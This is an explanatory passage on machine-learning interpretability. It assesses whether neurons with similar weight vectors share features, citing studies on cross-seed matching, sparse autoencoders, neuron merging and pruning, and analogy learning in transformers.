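Xu and colleagues describe a similar comparison that varies the initialization scale and keeps weight decay at 0.01. The initial weights have a standard deviation of $m^{-\gamma}$, where $m$ is the layer's width and $\gamma$ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For a layer of width 400, the standard deviations would be about 0.30, 0.05 and 0.008. As the initial weights became smaller, the cosines between the query weights showed stronger grouping, and the models progressed from memorizing their training examples to handling new numbers and finally the held-out pairs of instructions.

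In both comparisons, stronger alignment accompanied better generalization. But weight decay and initialization scale affect every part of a transformer, so either could improve generalization in some other way and align the rows as a side effect. And the weight-decay comparison used only one run per setting.

The row cosines are hard to interpret because of the freedom in attention weights described earlier. Weight decay removes some of this freedom, since most transformations of the query and key matrices change the sum of squared weights, but rotations don't. Suppose a query matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Replacing them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, gives the rows (4.24, 0) and (0, 1.41), which have a cosine of 0. If we do the same to the key matrix, the attention scores and the weight-decay penalty stay the same.

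The singular values of the query matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions, are 4.24 and 1.41 in both versions. When one singular value is much larger than the rest, most choices of rows will be nearly parallel or opposite. The aligned rows are therefore good evidence that the query and key matrices act mainly along a few directions, but much weaker evidence that particular rows have learned the same feature, because a rotation could produce different rows with the same effect.

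### Networks trained from different random seeds

If a direction appears in several networks trained from different random initial weights, it is unlikely to be due to one particular set of initial weights. We can compare first-layer weight vectors directly across networks because all the networks take the same pixels as input. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so we first match each neuron to the most similar one in the other network.

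Cosine similarity can fail to show that two convolutional kernels detect the same feature. Suppose every row of one 3×3 kernel is (−1, 1, 0) and every row of another is (0, −1, 1). Both detect the same vertical edge, and their outputs are the same map shifted sideways by one pixel, except at the image's borders. Yet their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

In deeper layers, the coordinates of two networks' weight vectors no longer correspond. Suppose unit 1 detects edges and unit 2 detects colour in network A, while network B has them in the opposite order. A neuron in the next layer that responds only to edges has weights (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so the cosine is 0 even though both neurons detect the same feature. To compare them, we first have to match the units in the previous layer, reorder the weights accordingly and correct for any difference in the units' scales.

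Mistakes in this matching lower the cosine. If 20% of the units in a wide layer are mismatched, and the weights are of similar size and average to zero, two neurons that do exactly the same thing have a cosine of about 0.8. If the units don't correspond one to one, no reordering makes the weight vectors comparable.

Activations avoid this problem. We can run two networks on the same inputs and list each neuron's outputs, so each position in the list refers to the same input in both networks. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason for using these lists instead of weight vectors. The lists describe what a neuron computes on the inputs it actually receives.

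Wang, Hu and colleagues compare groups of neurons as well as single ones. Let $X$ be a group of neurons in one network and $Y$ a group in the same layer of the other. The groups match if weighted sums of the activation lists in $Y$ can approximate every list in $X$, each with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ times that list's Euclidean length, and vice versa. They use weighted sums because the next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so two groups that can reproduce each other's outputs give it the same information. When each group has only one neuron, a match means that the cosine between the two activation lists is at least $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ in absolute value, which is 0.87 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

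To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers. It removes any neuron that the other network's remaining neurons can't approximate, and repeats this until no such neurons are left. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to two types of convolutional network, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each experiment, they trained five networks from different seeds and averaged the score over all ten pairs. Most convolutional layers had very low scores, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Scores were higher near the input, where the networks receive the same input data and the filters have few weights. They were often higher near the output too, where accurate networks must produce similar outputs. In a VGG network that had relatively low accuracy on ImageNet, the layers near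 the output didn't match well.

The researchers searched for the smallest groups of neurons that matched between the two networks and found very few small ones, even in layers near the input or output. Almost no single neuron in one network had a counterpart in the other.

The scores may understate how much the networks had in common, because a neuron that misses the threshold adds nothing to the score, however close it comes. Suppose the neurons in each network could reproduce 70% of the squared length of every activation list in the other. The error would be $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ of each list's length, so at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the score would be 0. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their networks learned different representations or whether their measure is unsuitable.

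*Convergent Learning*, the earlier study that compared neurons by the correlation between their outputs, found more agreement. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, networks trained from different initial weights shared some core representations, while rarer ones appeared in only some networks. In other cases, a neuron in one network corresponded to a small group in another. Neither study supports a complete one-to-one matching of neurons. Without such a matching, we can't put the inputs of deeper layers in the same order, so a low cosine between deeper weight vectors from two networks is almost no evidence of whether the neurons do the same thing.

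### Matching sparse autoencoders by cosine

Researchers can compare weight vectors across seeds more easily when they train several small networks on the same layer of one language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network of this kind. It learns to reconstruct the layer's activations while using only a few of its own neurons at a time, in the hope that each neuron will represent a single concept. In the version that Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, study, the reconstruction of an activation vector $x$ is

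$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{k=1}^{M} a_k\, w_k\, \phi\big(w_k \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_k\big),$$

where $\phi$ is an activation function such as ReLU, $b_k$ is a neuron's bias and $b_{\text{pre}}$ centres the input. The weight vector $w_k$ serves both as the direction that neuron $k$ detects and as the direction that it adds to the reconstruction.

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer receive the same coordinates in the same order, as first-layer neurons do with pixels. We can therefore take each neuron in one autoencoder, find the neuron in the other with the highest cosine similarity, and count how many of these similarities exceed a threshold. If the autoencoders were trained on different language models, we would again have to match the coordinates first.

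How consistent the learned features are across runs depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues rate TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $K$ largest responses to each input, as inconsistent. They cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that the features these autoencoders learn are highly sensitive to the random seed. Chen and colleagues rate autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages large total responses, as consistent. However, TopK gives a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

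The paper also proposes a new method, Group Bias Adaptation, which adjusts each neuron's bias during training so that the neuron fires rarely but doesn't stop altogether. In tests on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it achieved the better trade-off and learned more consistent features than the benchmark methods.

The share of neurons that match also depends on the threshold. Picking the best of many candidates raises the cosine expected by chance. In 1,024 dimensions, the best match among 50,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.13. A threshold of 0.7 is far above this, but neurons that represent different things can still pass it. Suppose one autoencoder has separate neurons for two concepts with perpendicular directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, while another has a neuron for their combination, $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The combined neuron has a cosine of 0.71 with each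 of the separate ones, so it counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

Two autoencoders can differ in this way without either being wrong. Chen and colleagues model each activation vector as a sparse sum of concept directions, and point out that the same activations can have several valid decompositions. For instance, if two concepts always occur together in fixed proportions, one neuron can represent both as well as two neurons could. Groups of neurons may therefore agree more closely than individual neurons do. Chen and colleagues cite Papadimitriou and co-authors (2025), who found that groups of autoencoder features remain stable across training runs.

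Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't prove that each neuron represents one concept. Under the conditions of the feature-averaging theorem, networks trained from different seeds would all learn the same class averages, so their neurons would match with cosines near 1. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method recovers all the true concept directions when the data follow their sparse model and meet certain conditions. Two successful runs must then agree because both are correct. Nobody has a list of the true directions for a real language model's activations to check the results against.

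## What tests connect similar weights to the features a network uses?

Suppose we find a group of neurons with similar weight vectors and conclude that they have learned a feature the network uses. That conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The neurons are more similar than chance and shared training data would make them.
2. They fire on the same inputs.
3. Their common direction matches a feature we can name.
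4. The network relies on that feature.

Any of these can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own test.

### Ruling out chance and shared data

Comparing cosines before and after training, as Xu and colleagues did for their MNIST kernels, shows which similarities were there from the start. It doesn't rule out similarity from shared training examples, which can give two neurons a cosine of 0.5 without any common pattern. To estimate how much similarity comes from shared examples, we can train a second network from the same initial weights on the same inputs, but with the labels shuffled at random so that patterns in the inputs no longer predict them.

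In a variant of the earlier example, inputs labelled 1 contain the pattern and inputs labelled −1 contain its opposite. The pattern still makes up 9% of each input's squared length, and the two neurons still share half of their 100 active inputs. With the correct labels, every example pushes the neurons the same way along the pattern, so the cosine between their first gradients is again about 0.95. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the pattern, so these pushes mostly cancel and the cosine averages about 0.5.

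Shuffling also makes the gradients in this example about a third as long. The neurons' weights then stay closer to their initial values, which lowers their cosine for a reason unrelated to patterns. Comparing the learned parts, $w_k - w_k(0)$, in the two networks is therefore fairer.

Weight similarity that also appears after training on shuffled labels can still reflect a real pattern in the inputs. For instance, if the labels average above zero, every neuron's first gradient contains some of the average input, whatever order the labels are in. The control shows only that the neurons can become similar without the correct labels.

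### Checking which inputs the neurons fire on

We can measure the overlap between two neurons with active sets $A$ and $B$ by $|A \cap B|/\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}$, the same ratio that gave their cosine on perpendicular inputs. Two unrelated neurons that fire independently on shares $p$ and $q$ of the inputs still have an overlap of about $\sqrt{pq}$. This chance level is 0.5 if each neuron fires half the time, but only 0.05 if each fires 5% of the time, so an overlap of 0.5 between the rarer neurons is ten times what chance would produce.

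For ReLU neurons without biases and normally distributed inputs, the overlap is $1 - t/\pi$, where $t$ is the angle between the weight vectors. A cosine of 0.9 gives an overlap of 0.86. The test therefore adds no information to the cosine in this case, but it does add information when the biases differ. The two parallel neurons with thresholds of 0 and 2 from the earlier example have an overlap of 0.21.

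We should measure the overlap on new inputs. A neuron that has memorized the noise in a training example responds strongly to that example, but in high dimensions the memorized noise hardly affects its response to other inputs. Two neurons that have memorized the same examples can therefore overlap more on the training data than on new data.

### Matching the direction to a pattern

In synthetic data, we know the patterns and can project each weight vector onto them. Liao and colleagues analyse their trained neurons this way. If the patterns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ are perpendicular and have length 1, a neuron's coefficient for pattern $j$ is $w_k \cdot M_j$. The cosine between two neurons then splits into one contribution per pattern:

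$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \sum_{j} \cos(w_1, M_j)\cos(w_2, M_j) + \text{a remainder}.$$

The rest of the cosine comes from directions outside the patterns, such as memorized noise. If two neurons have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and each has a cosine of 0.85 with the same pattern, that pattern contributes 0.72 of the 0.8. If the two neurons had instead learned the same average of five patterns, each pattern would contribute 0.2.

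Liao and colleagues' theory suggests that neurons will combine patterns when some patterns are rare. Let $\epsilon$ be the frequency of the rarest pattern divided by that of the most common. The theorem allows a neuron to combine up to about $d^{\,1-\epsilon^2}$ of the $d$ patterns, ignoring constants. With 100 patterns, that is two or three if $\epsilon$ is 0.9 and about 32 if it is 0.5. The theorem also guarantees that about $m\,d^{-1/\epsilon^2}$ of the $m$ neurons learn each pattern alone. For 10,000 neurons and 100 equally common patterns, that is about 100 neurons per pattern. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, this number is far below one, so the theorem no longer guarantees any such neurons.

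Photographs don't come with a list of patterns. Researchers can use class averages instead, as Li and colleagues did, but these usually overlap. We then have to fit all the coefficients together by least squares, because projecting onto one pattern at a time would count the overlapping part more than once. A good match also depends on the list containing the right patterns.

### Removing and merging the neurons

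Neurons with similar weight vectors can match a pattern perfectly and still have no effect on the output, for example if their output weights cancel. We can delete the whole group and measure the loss to find out whether the network relies on it. We can also merge the group into one neuron with the combined output weight to find out whether its members are interchangeable.

| Loss after deleting the group | Loss after merging the group | Likely explanation |
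|---|---|---|
| Rises sharply | Hardly changes | The network uses the shared direction, and the neurons are interchangeable |
| Rises sharply | Rises sharply | The network uses the differences between the neurons |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The group has little effect, or other neurons make up for it |

Deleting a single neuron isn't enough, because if 20 parallel neurons contribute equally, deleting one removes only 5% of their joint contribution. Deletion and merging tests also need a comparison, such as deleting other neurons with the same total contribution or merging the same number of dissimilar pairs. Without one, we can't tell whether the result depends on the similarity or whether any change of that size would have had the same effect.

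*Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes two sources of error. Deleting a neuron removes a step of the network's processing, while combining two neurons merges two steps into one. On a fully connected network trained on MNIST, combining clusters of neurons preserved accuracy significantly better than pruning, which only deletes neurons. This suggests that combining similar neurons does less harm than deleting them.

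The best evidence on whether similar neurons are interchangeable comes from merging them without further training. *Neuron Merging* (2020) removes neurons and uses cosine similarity to transfer their contributions to the ones that remain. With a VGG-16 network, this removed 64% of the parameters and left an accuracy of 93.16% on CIFAR-10. The merged network also reproduced the original's internal outputs better than a pruned network of the same shape, so the comparison isolates the benefit of transferring contributions to similar neurons.

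The identity behind that method requires an activation function like ReLU. In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) study the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. They trained ten networks on MNIST from different seeds, with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, and merged neurons without retraining. To choose which neurons to merge, they clustered neurons by either weights or outputs on sample images. They then built each replacement neuron either by averaging the old neurons' weights or by fitting new weights to the average of their outputs.

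Weights were particularly useful for choosing which neurons to replace, and outputs for building the replacement. Using outputs for the replacement makes sense because averaging neurons' weights doesn't average their outputs. If two neurons receive totals of 0 and 4, their sigmoid outputs are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. A neuron with their averaged weights would receive a total of 2 and output 0.88. The usefulness of weights for choosing neurons supports using them to find interchangeable ones, but the researchers clustered incoming weights, biases and output weights together. Including the output weights helped in preliminary experiments, so the incoming weights alone don't contain all the useful information.

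Similar neurons are also worth keeping in language models. *DOTResize* (2025) compares two ways of making these models narrower. One keeps only the neurons with the largest activations, and the other also redistributes the remaining neurons across them according to similarity. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was substantially lower with redistribution than without it, so the discarded neurons had been contributing something that similar neurons could partly take over.

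### What retraining hides

*Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* reports larger reductions, but most of its results come after retraining. In one experiment, a fully connected network that predicts chemical changes during combustion had 3,200 neurons in its first hidden layer. Merging neurons whose weight vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 left 2,205, and a second round at 0.8 left 1,105. A third round, at 0.999, reduced the next layer from 1,600 neurons to 1,309. The final network had 42% of the original parameters and gave almost the same results in a simulated turbulent flame.

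Chance can't explain so many matches. The network has 23 inputs, and among 3,200 random vectors of that dimension, fewer than ten pairs would have a cosine above 0.8. The validation loss fell from 0.0228 to 0.0143, but the researchers trained the network for another 5,000 steps after each round of merging, which could have repaired any damage. Xu and colleagues note that merging can harm a network that isn't extremely condensed, and that further training can reduce the harm.

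Merging neurons in the first layer also made the second layer's neurons look much more alike, even before any retraining. At a threshold slightly below 0.999, the third round might have left fewer than ten second-layer neurons. The paper leaves the cause open, but correlated inputs are a likely one. Suppose the first layer consists of groups of 100 identical neurons, and each weight in two second-layer neurons is the sum of a shared part of 0.1 and an unrelated random part of about 1. The cosine between the two neurons is then about 0.01. Merging a group adds up its 100 output weights, so the shared part grows to 10 and the random part only to about 10. The cosine rises to 0.5, although the neurons compute exactly what they did before and their data-weighted similarity would be unchanged.

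In a second experiment, the researchers merged neurons in MobileNetV2, a compact image network with 88.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After one round of merging and retraining, the network had 51% of its parameters and 88.01% accuracy. At 11.5% of the parameters, accuracy was 83.21%. Accuracy before retraining is a better test of whether the neurons were interchangeable. In the first round, it mostly stayed above 70% after a layer was merged, so the neurons were similar enough for the network to keep working but not interchangeable.

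Two details of this experiment weaken the connection between similarity and merging. First, it mostly compared single-channel 3×3 kernels, using a cosine threshold of 0.88. In a layer with 960 random kernels, about 175 pairs would exceed this threshold, and about three in ten kernels would have at least one match. Second, each kernel is applied to a different channel, so even identical kernels can give completely different outputs. The researchers therefore had to combine the channels as well, which they could do only approximately.

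The last merge used a threshold of only 0.4 and removed more than 60% of the remaining parameters, yet accuracy before retraining was 75.45%. Swapping two ReLU neurons at a cosine of 0.4 gives an error of about 91%, under the same assumptions that gave 18% at a cosine of 0.9. Classification accuracy can stay high despite large errors in individual neurons because it depends only on which output is largest. The loss and the change in the outputs are stricter measures.

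### Pruning by learned pattern

These compression results don't show which pattern the neurons had learned. In Liao and colleagues' model, neurons that specialize in a rare pattern have smaller weights, so pruning the neurons with the smallest weights mainly affects rare patterns. They prune these neurons temporarily during training and still update every neuron. Examples with rare patterns then produce larger errors and therefore larger updates, which strengthen the neurons that detect those patterns.

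They tested the method on image collections with far fewer examples of some classes than others. When the largest class in CIFAR-10 had 100 times as many examples as the smallest, pruning raised accuracy from 74.2% to 81.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 47.1% to 54.9% at the same imbalance. The gain was only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size, as we would expect if pruning mainly helps with rare patterns.

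However, the gap in accuracy between common and rare classes barely changed in the first case, from 5.69 points to 5.62, though it narrowed on CIFAR-100 from 7.11 to 4.38. These measurements don't show that the pruned neurons had learned rare patterns, since pruning could improve training in other ways. A more direct test would delete the neurons aligned with one pattern from a finished network, then measure the loss separately on inputs with and without that pattern. If the network relies on those neurons to detect the pattern, the loss should rise mainly on inputs that contain it.

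### When similar representations transfer knowledge

Xu, Yan and Zhang connect similarity to behaviour more directly, but they compare a network's representations of two inputs rather than the weight vectors of two neurons, so their results don't test whether neurons with similar weights share a feature. They do show how to test a claim about similarity by using it to predict what a network will be able to do.

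A network learns that a chair is for resting, that a sofa is for resting and that a sofa is furniture. The task is to conclude by analogy that a chair is furniture, which is not in the training data. In general, there are $N$ pairs of entities $a_i$ and $a_i'$. Both have the property $b_i$, but the training data include a further property $c_i$ only for $a_i'$.

In the simplified transformer, the matrix $V$ that produces the entities' representations belongs to an attention layer, and a linear layer follows it. Training adjusts the attention layer, including $V$, before the linear layer. Xu, Yan and Zhang prove three results about the order of the facts:

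- **All facts together.** The cosine between $Va_i$ and $Va_i'$ approaches 1, and the network draws every analogy correctly. The proof requires the facts about $b_i$ to appear more often than those about $c_i$.
- **Similarity first.** If the network learns that both entities have $b_i$ before it learns about $c_i$, the cosine again approaches 1 and every analogy succeeds.
- **Similarity last.** If it first learns that $a_i$ has $b_i$ and $a_i'$ has $c_i$, and only later that $a_i'$ also has $b_i$, the cosine stays near 0. The success rate is $1/N$, no better than guessing, even though the network fits the training data in each phase.

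The explanation resembles the one for neurons with the same active set. When two entities have the same correct answer, early training adds nearly the same vector to both representations, and this shared part becomes larger than their random initial values. The linear layer then learns to produce $c_i$ from $Va_i'$, and it also produces $c_i$ from $Va_i$ because the two vectors are nearly parallel. When the entities start with different answers, training moves their representations in nearly perpendicular directions.

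The third result assumes that $V$ stays fixed during the second phase, so the representations cannot align later. But the failure also occurred without this assumption. When the researchers trained all the layers of a one-layer transformer throughout, learning similarity last gave a cosine of only 0.44 and a success rate of 0.7%.

They also trained a GPT-2 model on artificial facts and fine-tuned three existing language models on facts about everyday objects. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two entities' representations, followed by the success rate.

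| Model | All facts together | Similarity first | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 0.920, 100% | 0.969, 100% | 0.001, 0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.995, 100% | 0.798, 100% | 0.433, 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 0.817, 73% | 0.799, 86% | 0.643, 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.849, 85% | 0.797, 72% | 0.746, 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.379, 84% | 0.376, 75% | 0.270, 34% |

In every model, learning similarity last gives both the lowest cosine and the lowest success rate. Otherwise, the cosine predicts success poorly. Of Llama's other two conditions, the one with the higher cosine has the lower success rate. In Qwen-3-8B, the same two conditions differ by only 0.003 in cosine but by nine percentage points in success rate. The models also share no cosine threshold for success. A one-layer transformer trained on all kinds of fact equally often completed every analogy correctly at a cosine of 0.67, while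 Llama's success rate was 53% at 0.64.

All the cosines in Llama and Qwen-2.5 exceed 0.6, which Xu, Yan and Zhang attribute to training that squeezes representations into a narrow cone. We would need the cosines between unrelated entities in the same model to judge how much of the similarity is specific to the pair. In Qwen-3-8B, the full representations separated the conditions less clearly, so they used only the top 20% of activations in part of the network. This may remove irrelevant components, but the result is weaker evidence than the others because they chose the measure after seeing that the full comparison was less clear.

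Pretrained models may also have learned that chairs are furniture before the experiment. This could explain why Llama and the Qwen models succeed on a third to a half of the analogies even when they learn similarity last, whereas GPT-2 almost never succeeds on artificial facts.

The order of training could also affect success in other ways. For example, when similarity comes last, the network could forget some facts about $c_i$ because the final phase contains none of them. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping all the training facts available throughout. The network learns that $A$ leads to $B$ and that $B$ leads to $C$, and has to conclude that $A$ leads to $C$. Xu, Yan and Zhang prove that in their model it succeeds if training also includes the fact that $B$ leads to $B$, which gives $A$ and $B$ the same correct answer. With these extra facts, GPT-2 reached a cosine of 0.964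 and a success rate of 99.7%. Without them, the cosine was 0.016 and the success rate was 0%.

This is strong evidence that the extra facts produce both the similarity and the success, but it doesn't settle whether the similarity itself contributes to the success. A more direct test would be to move the representations of $A$ and $B$ together or apart in a trained network, without changing anything else, and check whether the success rate changes.
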